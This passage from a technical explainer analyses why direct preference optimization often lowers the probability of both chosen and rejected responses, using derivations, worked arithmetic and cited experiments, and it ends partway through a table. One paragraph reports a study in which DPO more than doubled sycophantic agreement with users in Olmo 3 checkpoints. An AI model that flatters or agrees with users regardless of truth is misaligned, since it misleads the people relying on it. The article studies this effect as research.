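# The asymmetry between suppressing rejected responses and boosting chosen ones in preference tuning

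## Preference tuning and the unexpected fall of chosen responses

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. Each comparison contains a prompt, a chosen response, which a rater preferred, and a rejected response. Developers usually run this stage late, after the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has been trained to imitate good answers. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning.

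In many preference tuning runs, chosen and rejected responses both become less probable, although one would expect the chosen ones to become more probable. The probability of the rejected responses falls further. Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that making a response less likely is easier than making a particular good response more likely, so training mostly lowers the probability of rejected responses.

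### How a model assigns probability to a response

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Since a product of hundreds of fractions is awkward to handle, researchers take the natural logarithm, and the product becomes a sum. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁ to yₙ, under a model π:

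log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This is the response's log-probability, measured in nats. A rise of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7, and a rise of ten nats by about 22,000.

A large change in a response's log-probability can be a modest change at every token. Suppose a response has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.50, which is fairly confident. The response's log-probability is then about −139 nats, a probability near 10⁻⁶⁰. Any particular long response is very improbable, even one that is typical of what the model writes. If the log-probability rises by ten nats, spread evenly over the 200 tokens, each token's probability rises from 0.50 to about 0.53.

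### From imitation to comparison

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which usually comes before preference tuning, trains the model to imitate given responses. *WildTrace* (2026) describes its loss as the negative log-probability of the target response, normally computed over the response tokens only, with the prompt as context. Each term in this loss raises the probability of a target token. No term refers to responses the model should avoid, and their probabilities can rise too. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on correct solutions to school math problems and found that the log-probabilities of incorrect solutions also rose, staying close to those of the correct ones.

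A preference pair supplies the missing negative example. The two responses may come from the model in training (on-policy data) or from somewhere else (off-policy data), and the rater may be a person or another model. Sometimes nobody compares the two texts, and the larger model's answer is assumed to be better. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes such pairs for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025. The chosen response comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model of the same family.

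Preference tuning also uses a reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before tuning. This comes from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first train a separate reward model to score responses as raters would. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the reference. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and because without a penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

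### The DPO loss and its gradient

Rafailov and colleagues started from the fact that this penalised problem has an exact solution. Write π₀ for the reference model and r(x, y) for the reward. The best possible model is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But the equation can be solved for the reward:

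r(x, y) = β · [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons. Under this formula, the probability that a rater prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x), which cancels in the subtraction. The two models can compute all the remaining terms.

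Let y⁺ be the chosen response and y⁻ the rejected one, and write Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ for their changes in log-probability since the reference model:

Δ⁺ = log π(y⁺ | x) − log π₀(y⁺ | x)

Δ⁻ = log π(y⁻ | x) − log π₀(y⁻ | x)

The margin is m = Δ⁺ − Δ⁻, and the DPO loss for one pair is

L = −log σ(β · m)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between zero and one. Training averages L over all pairs and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The quantity β · Δ often goes by the name of implicit reward, because it stands where the reward model's score used to stand.

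The gradient, which gives the direction of the parameter update, is

∇L = −β · σ(−β · m) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

Gradient descent moves against ∇L, so the first term in the bracket pushes up the probability of the chosen response and the second pushes down that of the rejected one. The weight σ(−β · m) equals one half at the start, when the model and the reference are identical. It approaches one for pairs that the model orders wrongly and shrinks toward zero as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could make the model degenerate.

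The same weight multiplies both terms, so at every training step the loss pushes the chosen response's log-probability up exactly as strongly as it pushes the rejected response's down. If the two change by different amounts, the difference must come from how the model's parameters convert these equal and opposite pushes into changes in probability.

### Only the margin counts

The cancellation of Z(x) makes DPO practical, and it has a side effect. Add any number of nats to both Δ⁺ and Δ⁻, or take any number away, and the loss stays the same. With β = 0.1:

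| Change in chosen response (nats) | Change in rejected response (nats) | Margin (nats) | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +10 | −10 | 20 | 0.127 |
| −3 | −23 | 20 | 0.127 |
| −50 | −70 | 20 | 0.127 |

In the second row, the chosen response becomes about 22,000 times more likely than before, which is the result one would hope for. In the third row, the chosen response becomes about twenty times less likely. Both rows have the same loss, −log σ(2), or about 0.127, and the same weight in the gradient.

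This is easy to check in code. The implementation that Lambert reproduces takes the log-probability of each response under each model and combines these four numbers into a single difference before computing the loss. It also calculates the change in each response's log-probability separately, but only for the training logs, so a developer can see the chosen response becoming less likely even though the optimiser does not use that information.

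Preference accuracy, a common measure of success, has the same limitation. It is the share of pairs on which the model has raised the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that both responses may lose probability even when their ratio shifts in favor of the chosen one. A training run can therefore finish with low loss and high accuracy while every chosen response in the dataset has become less likely.

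### The reports of 2024

The loss would not prevent the probability of chosen responses from falling, but nothing so far implies that it will fall. Evidence that it does accumulated in early 2024. Later papers usually credit the finding to Arka Pal and colleagues, whose *Smaug* appeared that February and proposed an extra penalty term to stop the decline.

Two papers followed in April. For the mathematics problems already mentioned, Pang and colleagues sampled 30 solutions per problem from the model and paired solutions that reached the right answer with solutions that did not. Under standard DPO with β = 0.1, the log-probability of the chosen solutions fell during training, and it fell more when the model had first gone through SFT on those same solutions. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions kept widening, and accuracy on the test problems still rose from 55.6% before training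 to 61.8%. When the team added an SFT-style term that rewards the chosen solution directly, its log-probability rose and accuracy reached 73.1%. This does not prove that the fall in log-probability limited accuracy under standard DPO, since the added term also changes what the model learns from each pair.

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) saw the same pattern in a much smaller model, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, which they trained to summarise Reddit posts. When they started with an SFT stage, the implicit rewards of both the chosen and rejected summaries fell while the margin between them grew. Without that stage, the rewards showed little visible trend, and those of the chosen summaries stayed above zero. The paper described the decline as already "well observed" and argued that it should be expected after SFT. SFT before DPO is common because the original DPO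 recipe recommends it, using the chosen responses, whenever the model that generated the data is unavailable.

In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia on Anthropic-HH, a public set of human comparisons between assistant replies. Chosen responses lost an average of 11.90 nats of log-probability and rejected ones 26.35, for a margin of 14.45. A chosen response that fell by the average amount became roughly 150,000 times less likely. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3 8B for four passes over a summarisation dataset and tracked individual responses. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% went on losing it in each of the next three. Both experiments ran longer than the single pass that is now common, so their totals probably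 overstate the changes in a typical run, but the direction was already clear after one pass in the Llama experiment.

### Likelihood displacement and drift

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this phenomenon likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It occurs when training reduces the preference loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the chosen responses. The same definition applies to a single pair.

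The definition does not mention rejected responses, but under DPO it implies that they fall too. Training starts from the reference model, where every margin is zero and the loss is 0.693. Because the loss is a convex, decreasing function of the margin, the average loss can be below 0.693 only if the average margin is positive. If chosen responses have fallen on average, rejected ones must therefore have fallen further.

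The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt sum to one. When both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses that no rater compared for that prompt must gain it. Drift is this movement of probability toward responses outside the training pairs. It may be harmless, as when a paraphrase of the chosen response gains the probability, but it may also be harmful. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026), a study of models that adjust sound settings on request, describes offline DPO as having tunnel vision because it supervises only the two responses in each pair, while the probabilities of all other responses change without supervision.

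The reference model protects against this less than the original problem suggests. The KL penalty in that problem covers every possible response, but Pipano and colleagues proved that a version penalising only the responses in the dataset leads to exactly the same DPO loss. Minimising that loss on a finite set of pairs therefore does not by itself keep the probabilities of other responses close to the reference model's.

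### DPO in 2025 and 2026

DPO is still widely used, although reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers now takes up much of the effort in post-training. *WildTrace* lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three typical parts of a modern post-training recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses DPO for its preference-tuning stage. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes DPO on more than 200,000 pairs and names Qwen 3, Llama 4 and Phi-4 among earlier open models that relied on it. *Limite 1B* (November 2026) describes a small mathematics model that received 140 DPO updates of 128 pairs each before reinforcement learning.

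Some of these runs use a length-normalised loss, which averages the log-probability changes over tokens instead of summing them as the original does, so their values of β are not directly comparable with the 0.1 above. For a pair of 200-token responses, Limite's β of 5 corresponds to 0.025 on the summed scale. Like the original, the normalised loss does not change when both responses shift by the same amount, but that amount is now measured per token.

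Several developers have moved to online DPO, in which the model generates new responses during training and a judge or reward model ranks them. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that online DPO aligned its models with human preferences significantly better than offline DPO and helped with artefacts such as answers that never end. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on the Swiss AI Initiative's open models, offline DPO left the 8-billion-parameter model's score on an instruction-following benchmark almost unchanged (80.2 before, 80.0 after), while online DPO from the same checkpoint raised it to 86.1. The 70-billion-parameter model still needed an offline stage first, because online training alone made its answers short and brittle. Preference tuning as a whole raised the average score on the project's development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the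 larger.

Gains of that size give developers good reason to keep the preference-tuning stage, but its other effects on a model may persist after it ends. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often successive checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 showed sycophantic agreement with the user. The rate more than doubled after DPO and persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed. Training only on pairs built from a large and a small model produced a higher rate than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model. Because the study did not measure log-probabilities, it cannot show whether likelihood displacement played any part.

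## The argument that suppressing is easier than boosting

Although DPO pushes equally hard on both log-probabilities, in many runs the rejected response moves much further than the chosen one. The task-difficulty view attributes this to a difference between the two tasks. A model can avoid a bad answer by writing almost anything else, but it can produce a particular good answer only by getting every token right. The argument has four premises:

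1. The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and the rejected response.
2. Lowering the probability of a disfavoured sequence is easier than raising the probability of a specific good one.
3. Training therefore widens the margin mainly by lowering rejected responses.
4. The probability that rejected responses lose must go to other responses, and the training data do not show which ones.

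The conclusion is drift: the model moves toward responses that no rater compared.

Premise 1 follows from the formula, and the first half of premise 4 follows because the probabilities of all responses sum to one. On the second half, Mouiche and Bahi point out that the DPO objective does not specify how probability should be redistributed as the margin grows. Lambert describes the same pattern in his textbook and adds that its exact practical impact is not well known. The disagreement is over premises 2 and 3.

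Even if all four premises are true, they do not explain why the chosen response becomes less likely. When training lowers the probability of the rejected response, the freed probability could go to the chosen response or anywhere else. The premises imply only that the rejected response's probability should fall by more than the chosen response's rises. Explaining the drop in the chosen response requires a further premise, that lowering the rejected response also lowers the chosen one.

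Any particular long response is so improbable that removing it entirely frees almost no probability for other responses. The model drifts noticeably only if training on one rejected response also lowers the probability of many similar responses, which together hold a meaningful share of the total.

### Where the claim came from

The four-premise argument is a composite. Several papers supply parts of it, and they mean different things by "easier".

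Feng, Qin and colleagues gave an early version of premise 2 in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (April 2024). They treated the loss as a function of two variables, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and concluded from its gradient that DPO lowers the rejected probability faster than it raises the chosen one. In their words, models therefore "easily learn how to avoid generating responses that humans disprefer", but have difficulty producing preferred ones. Feng and colleagues inferred ease of learning from the size of the gradient and left experiments for later work.

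Feng and colleagues also found the opposite pattern in one case. When the chosen response is very improbable and the rejected one very probable, the loss rapidly raises the probability of the chosen response and barely changes that of the rejected one. The asymmetry they describe is therefore a tendency that develops as the margin between the two responses grows, not a fixed difference between suppressing and boosting.

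Two months later, *3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) described three tendencies of DPO. The probability of rejected responses drops drastically, training loses its ability to steer the chosen responses and ends up only suppressing the rejected ones, and probability spreads to responses outside the dataset. The first version of the paper called the second tendency "degradation into LLM unlearning", after the practice of training a model to forget something. A revised version calls it "degradation into response suppression". These claims are close to premises 3 and 4.

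They also tested the idea on a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Eight of the responses appeared in the training pairs and began with a probability of 0.12 each, while the other two never appeared. At first, training boosted the chosen responses and suppressed the rejected ones. Later, as the probabilities of the rejected responses approached zero, the chosen responses began to decline too, and the two unseen responses gained probability.

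The two versions differ on why the probability of chosen responses declines. In the first, it is likely to "decrease randomly" once the training pressure to raise it has faded. In the revision, Yan and colleagues write that it tends to fall along with that of rejected responses because the two kinds of response often share tokens and patterns. This fills the gap in the argument, but the mechanism is unrelated to how hard it is to suppress or boost a response.

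In *Rethinking DPO* (June 2025), Cho, Oh and colleagues blamed the "dominant influence" that rejected responses have on the loss. They argued that training can minimise the loss by lowering the probability of rejected responses alone. They also explicitly linked drift to a fall in the probability of both responses in a pair.

More recently, *ACPO* (2026) tracked implicit rewards under standard DPO in models that process both images and text. The chosen response's reward rose briefly and then declined, ending near +2, while the rejected response's reward ended near −25. The rejected response therefore accounted for about 25 of the 27 units between them. The paper concludes that DPO meets the margin "largely by suppressing overall likelihood". But if these rewards follow the usual definition, a value of +2 means that the chosen response was still more probable than under the reference model.

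The task-difficulty view has not become the standard explanation. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) begins its overview with several works that identify pairs of similar responses as the cause, though they measure similarity differently.

### Four meanings of "easier"

Premise 2 is difficult to test without a definition of "easier". Suppose Anna and Ben stand at the same height on a hillside, and a photographer wants Anna ten metres higher than Ben. Anna can climb, Ben can descend, or both can move.

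Descending is easier in two ways. Ben has more room to move, because the valley floor is 500 metres below them and the summit is only 15 metres above, and he has more routes, because a dozen paths lead down and only one leads up. Climbing is easier in that Anna can move faster, because the path up has a chairlift and the paths down cross loose stones. Either of them could satisfy the photographer alone, so neither has an advantage there. If a single long staircase replaced the dozen paths down, Ben would still have more room but no longer more routes.

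All four meanings apply to preference tuning.

A response's log-probability has more room to fall than to rise. It cannot go above zero, which corresponds to certainty, but it has no lower limit. A response at −139 nats can gain at most 139 nats but can lose any amount.

One improbable token is enough to make a whole response improbable, but a response becomes nearly certain only if every token does. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) reports an example from its token-level analysis, in which a significant part of likelihood displacement appeared to come from outlier tokens that sharply lowered the probability of the whole response.

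"Easier" can mean that the same amount of training by gradient descent moves the rejected response further than the chosen one. Feng and colleagues and Yan and colleagues use the word in this sense, but their calculations concern plain probabilities. Training pushes equally on the two log-probabilities, so the claim depends on whether movement is measured in probabilities or log-probabilities.

Suppression is easier than boosting in one sense if it can minimise the loss without any help from boosting. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) proved this for an idealised case in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for each response. The loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of all rejected responses go to zero and every chosen response keeps some probability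 above zero, however small. Nearly all the probability can end up on responses that never appeared in training. According to Fisch and colleagues, a larger β can slow the approach to such a solution but cannot prevent it.

Boosting alone would also be enough to produce a margin of 20 nats, so sufficiency favours suppression less clearly than this theorem might suggest. The loss is equally low whether the rejected response falls by 20 nats or the chosen one rises by 20, and a chosen response that starts at −139 nats has ample room to rise that far.

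The meaning of "easier" matters most for premise 3, which is about what training actually does. Gradient descent follows the local slope of the loss, regardless of how far each response could eventually move or whether a solution could involve only one response. Room and sufficiency therefore describe where training could end, while speed directly affects where it goes. The number of ways to move may matter indirectly, because every update changes parameters that many responses share, and an accidental change to one token is enough to make a long response much less likely.

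### Permitting a fall and predicting one

Premise 1 on its own amounts to a weaker claim, that the loss under-specifies the outcome. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.40 and the rejected one 0.10, and training raises the ratio between them from 4 to 5. Many outcomes fit:

| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
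| Both rise | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| Both fall | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.76 |

The last three rows have the same margin and so the same loss, but only the bottom row involves drift. Under-specification permits that row but gives no reason to expect it over the other two. Experiments also show that the loss alone does not determine whether drift occurs. In the Pythia summarisation runs by Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, training with the same loss clearly lowered the probability of chosen summaries only when it followed an SFT stage.

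Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. They list three explanations for why the probabilities of both responses fall: similarity between the responses, unequal rates of change in their probabilities, and the squeezing effect, in which lowering one output's probability shifts probability toward the output that is already most likely. They argue that work on these explanations largely overlooks the limitation of the loss itself.

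This is a fair criticism of an account based only on rates of change, but the task-difficulty view already includes the limitation as its first premise. Guo and colleagues also need an extra assumption to explain why the probabilities fall. They note that pretraining and SFT leave both responses far more probable than meaningless text. Further training then tends to lower those probabilities through catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier learning as it learns something else. Once the margin is large, the gradient is too weak to restore them. On this account, the chosen response becomes less probable because its probability starts unusually high, whether or not suppression is the easier task.

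Their mathematical result shows what a fully specified loss would look like. They split the DPO loss into a part that uses the preference labels and a part that holds the model near the reference. Standard DPO computes the second part only on the labelled pairs. If that part covers all possible responses and an optimal model π* exists, then for some constant C:

π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) = C for responses without labels

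π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) > C for chosen responses

π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) < C for rejected responses

These ratios must average to one when weighted by the reference probabilities. With a single pair, the chosen response has the largest ratio, so its probability must rise. This result assumes a model that can represent any distribution, so it ignores the effects of shared parameters. Such a loss makes premise 1 false, so both accounts predict that it should help. Its success would therefore not refute the task-difficulty view.

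In *C2-DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what training will do, beyond showing what it permits. They studied the problem mentioned earlier, in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. Each of these responses contributes π · log(π / π₀) to the penalty. This term is negative when the response's probability falls below its reference probability, and it reaches its minimum at 1/e, or about 37%, of the reference probability. Lowering the probability of a response in the dataset can therefore reduce the total penalty.

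They proved that the optimal solution lowers the log-probability of such a response, whether chosen or rejected, by at least one nat whenever some response outside the dataset has an equal or higher reward. This condition is probably common, since a dataset often contains only two of the many possible answers to a prompt. But the original problem, which penalizes every response, leads to the same DPO loss and has no such bonus, so the loss alone cannot explain why training would approach one solution and not the other.

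Unlike under-specification, the task-difficulty view predicts the direction of change, because it implies that lowering the rejected response should account for most of the margin. The *ACPO* measurements fit this prediction, as does the Pythia run by Mouiche and Bahi, in which rejected responses fell by more than the entire margin. The contrast between the summarisation runs with and without SFT is harder to interpret. SFT has already raised the chosen responses, leaving less room to raise them further, which fits the task-difficulty view. But it also creates the high starting point from which Guo and colleagues expect a decline.

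## How far, and in how many ways, a response can be lowered or raised

Arithmetic can largely settle whether a response has more room to fall than to rise, whether it has more ways to fall, and whether suppression alone can satisfy the loss. All three claims are true in some form, but for long responses the advantage to suppression is smaller than it first appears, and part of it applies to chosen and rejected responses alike.

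### Ceiling and floor

A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so training can raise a chosen response's log-probability only by its distance from zero under the reference model. Any further margin must come from lowering the rejected response's log-probability, which has no lower bound. This limit matters more when the chosen response starts close to zero.

If a model gives each token of a 200-token chosen response a probability of 0.8, the response's log-probability is 200 × ln 0.8, or about −44.6 nats, so it can rise by at most 44.6 nats. With β = 0.1 and no change in the rejected response, that rise would cut the DPO loss from 0.693 to 0.011. The gradient weight would also fall from 0.5 to about 0.011, so the pair would have almost no effect on training by the time the chosen response reached a probability of 1.

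The ceiling matters much more for short or memorised responses. A one-word answer with a probability of 0.5 can gain only 0.69 nats, which alone would lower the loss from 0.693 to 0.659. A 200-token response at 0.99 per token starts at −2.0 nats, and raising it to certainty would lower the loss only to 0.598. In such cases nearly all of the margin has to come from the rejected response. SFT on the chosen responses also leaves less room to raise them, but it would have to bring the typical token's probability in a 200-token response above 0.905 before the ceiling ruled out a gain of 20 nats.

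The claim also depends on whether we measure probability or log-probability. The example response has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, which can rise by almost 1 but can barely fall. Log-probability is the right scale for asking what lowers the loss, since the loss is a function of log-probabilities, but plain probability determines what the model writes.

### Ways down and ways up

A response's log-probability is a sum over tokens, and so is the margin. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes it out in this form. If aₜ is the change in log-probability at token t since the reference model, then, leaving out the factor β:

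m = Σ aₜ (over the chosen response) − Σ aₜ (over the rejected response)

Each term in these sums has an upper bound but no lower bound. In the example, raising a token's probability from 0.8 to 1, the maximum, adds only 0.22 nats. But cutting a single token's probability from 0.8 to 10⁻⁸ lowers the response's log-probability by 18.2 nats, making the response 80 million times less likely. To raise the log-probability by 18.2 nats, the model would have to raise all 200 tokens to about 0.876, or at least 82 of them to 1.

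This contrast is the strongest intuition behind the task-difficulty view. It counts routes, however, and a route can be available without being cheap.

### The distance to be covered

A model sets probabilities through the scores that enter the softmax, known as logits, so one way to measure the difficulty of a change is to ask how far the logits have to move. Suppose that training could adjust the logit of every token in the response independently, while the logits of all competing tokens stayed fixed. Moving a token from probability p to probability q then requires a logit change of

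ln(q / (1 − q)) − ln(p / (1 − p))

The total distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This measure suits plain gradient descent, which moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest per unit of distance.

Cutting one token's probability from 0.8 to 10⁻⁸ moves its logit by 19.8 and lowers the response's log-probability by 18.2 nats. Lowering all 200 tokens from 0.8 to 0.730 lowers the response's log-probability by the same amount, but moves each logit by 0.39, for a total distance of 0.39 × √200, or 5.5. Raising all 200 tokens from 0.8 to 0.876 moves each logit by 0.57, for a total distance of 8.1. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts.

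| Change in the response (nats) | Rise spread over 200 tokens | Fall spread over 200 tokens | Fall at one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 2.3 |
| 18.2 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 19.8 |
| 40 | 33.5 | 10.5 | 41.6 |
| 60 | impossible | 14.3 | 61.6 |

Lowering is easier than raising in every row, but the one-token cut is the hardest route wherever all three exist. At least in this example, the "one bad token" intuition is therefore right that lowering is easier but wrong about why.

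The asymmetry comes from how the slope of the log-probability changes with p, the token's probability. When a token's logit moves by a small amount, its log-probability changes by 1 − p times that amount. At p = 0.8 the slope is 0.2 in both directions, so a change of one nat requires nearly the same logit movement either way. The slope shrinks toward zero as the token's probability rises, so each further gain requires a larger movement, and it grows toward one as the probability falls, so each further loss requires a smaller movement. The asymmetry is therefore almost absent at the start of training and appears only after large changes.

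Which of the two falls requires less change depends on how one measures distance. Adding the absolute changes together gives 19.8 for the one-token cut, 78 for the spread fall and 114 for the spread rise, so the one-token cut becomes the smallest. Counting only the largest single change reverses the order again, with 19.8 for the cut, 0.39 for the spread fall and 0.57 for the spread rise. The spread fall requires less change than the spread rise under all three measures. The runs by Cho and colleagues and by Pipano and colleagues used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter separately. AdamW behaves more like the largest-change measure, which favours spreading the change, than like the other two, although it acts on parameters and not on logits.

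### Responses with a few uncertain tokens

Suppose each of a response's 200 tokens starts at probability 0.99, though in real responses the probability varies from token to token. Lowering the response's log-probability by 18.2 nats then takes a logit change with a Euclidean norm of 33.3 if the fall is spread evenly over all 200 tokens, 22.8 if it is confined to one token, and 18.3 if it is divided equally among four. Pushing a few tokens well down takes less change than moving them all a little, because at 0.99 a token's log-probability changes by only 0.01 nats per unit of logit. The intuition that a response is lowered through one bad token is therefore roughly right when the model writes the response with great confidence.

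A more typical response combines many confident tokens with a few uncertain ones. Suppose 190 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and ten have a probability of 0.014. The total is again −44.6 nats. The model can gain 18.2 nats by raising only the ten uncertain tokens to 0.086, a distance of 6.0, and leaving the other 190 unchanged. Lowering the same ten tokens by the same total takes a distance of 5.8. The two distances are nearly equal because uncertain tokens have a slope close to one in both directions.

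Measurements suggest that real responses resemble this case. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured the gradient size for each token in a small sample of responses, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Most tokens had very small gradients and a few had very large ones. Throughout training, less probable tokens tended to have larger gradients. Both patterns held in chosen and rejected responses, as expected from the slope 1 − p. The gradient acts mainly on uncertain tokens, which can move almost as easily up as down.

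The number of ways to lower a response matters more for accidental changes than for deliberate ones. Suppose that training on other examples randomly shifts every logit in a response, with a standard deviation of one. A downward shift lowers the response's log-probability more than an upward shift of the same size raises it. The average loss is about 16 nats in the example with every token at 0.8, and about 1.3 nats in the mixed example. Random shifts therefore tend to make a response less likely whether it is chosen or rejected, so they add nothing to the margin on average. They may help explain why chosen responses fall, but not why rejected ones fall further.

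### What suppression alone can achieve

The DPO loss approaches zero only as the margin grows without limit. Because of the ceiling, a chosen response can add only a finite amount to that margin, so the rest must come from the rejected response. The converse of the theorem by Fisch and colleagues therefore also holds. In their idealised case, the loss reaches its minimum only if the probabilities of the rejected responses go to zero, but the chosen responses don't have to become more likely.

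Cho and colleagues make the same argument with a single pair. They plot the loss for a reference model that gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest when the rejected response has zero probability and the chosen one has any nonzero probability. In one of their proofs, a model that gives the chosen response 0.1 and the rejected response zero minimises the loss, even though the chosen response has lost three quarters of its probability.

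In their example, the chosen response's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1 while the rejected one's falls from 0.1 to 10⁻¹⁰. With β = 0.1, the loss drops to 0.135. If the rejected response stays at 0.1 instead, the chosen one can rise no higher than 0.9, and the loss drops only to 0.653. This difference comes from the starting probabilities, because a response at 0.4 has less than one nat of room to rise. Long responses usually have far more.

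The edge of the plot also includes the desired outcome, where the chosen response has probability one and the rejected response has probability zero.

In a small experiment, the same team trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over one percent of UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. Under DPO, both responses became less likely, and the rejected one fell further. When the team added an SFT-style term for the chosen responses, their probability moved toward 100% and that of the rejected ones toward zero. So even a small model can be trained to give specific long responses a probability near 100% when the loss rewards this. However, a hundred passes over a few hundred pairs amounts to memorisation, so the result does not show that it is easy to make good responses more likely in general.

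### An optimum that lowers both responses

Asadi and colleagues analyzed the minimum differently, using a problem in which the KL penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The exact solution shows why the optimum of this problem tends to lower the probability of both responses in a pair.

At an optimum, moving a tiny amount of probability from one response to another cannot improve the objective. Probability on a response outside the dataset carries no penalty, so it earns that response's reward. Let r̂ be the highest such reward. Probability on a response y inside the dataset earns its reward minus the marginal penalty, r(x, y) − β · [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) + 1]. Setting the two equal gives

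log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) = (r(x, y) − r̂) / β − 1

This holds as long as the resulting probabilities of the responses in the dataset sum to less than one, which is rarely a problem when responses are long. Suppose β is 0.1, the chosen response has a reward of 1.0, the rejected one has 0.0, and the best response outside the dataset has 1.2. The chosen response then falls by 3 nats and the rejected one by 13. The chosen response would rise only if its reward exceeded that of every response outside the dataset by more than β.

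In the original problem, where the penalty covers all responses, the change in log-probability is r(x, y) / β − log Z(x). The margin is 10 nats in both problems. The two solutions differ only in the amount they subtract from both responses. That amount cancels in the loss, so both problems lead to the same training procedure.

The result shows that a sensible-looking objective can favour lowering both responses, but not that suppressing is easier than boosting. The −1 in the formula applies equally to chosen and rejected responses, so it does not affect the margin. The rejected response falls further simply because its reward is lower, which is also true in the original problem.

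There are also reasons to doubt that training approaches this solution. Pipano and colleagues point out that it can give zero probability to responses outside the dataset. When the formula above applies, every such response with a reward below r̂ gets zero probability, however likely it was under the reference model. Asadi and colleagues found much milder behaviour in practice. They trained Zephyr-7B with several values of β, sampled 32 new responses for each test prompt and estimated how far the model had moved from its reference. Larger values of β kept it closer, even though the penalty did not apply to the sampled responses. They suggest that the loss does little to move probability among responses that are very different from those in the training pairs.

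Pipano and colleagues state that their theory describes optimal solutions, not the behaviour of the optimiser. They partly tested the theory by replacing the KL penalty with one whose minimum lies at the reference probability instead of at 37% of it, which removes the bonus for lowering a response. Chosen summaries still lost probability, though less than under DPO, so the bonus cannot be the only cause of the decline. The experiment does not show how much the bonus contributes, because the new loss also strengthens the pull toward the reference whenever a response's probability falls, and that alone could explain the smaller decline.

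### Where chosen responses lose their probability

The arithmetic doesn't show whether long responses actually fall a little at every token or a lot at a few. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* measured this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after one pass of DPO over UltraFeedback. Most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats in either direction. The paper also recorded the change at the token that fell furthest in each response, and the distribution of these changes peaked near −10 nats.

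If the changes followed a bell curve with 95% of them between −2.5 and 2.5, the lowest of 300 would usually be around −3.6. The typical lowest value is −10, so most responses contain at least one token that has fallen far more than the rest.

The paper's counts for two other models show the concentration more precisely. A token is an outlier if it lost more than 2 nats.

| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
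|---|---|---|
| Tokens measured | 58,655 | 55,261 |
| Average change per token (nats) | −0.30 | −0.16 |
| Share of tokens that were outliers | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| Average change among outliers (nats) | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Largest single fall (nats) | 22.6 | 57.4 |

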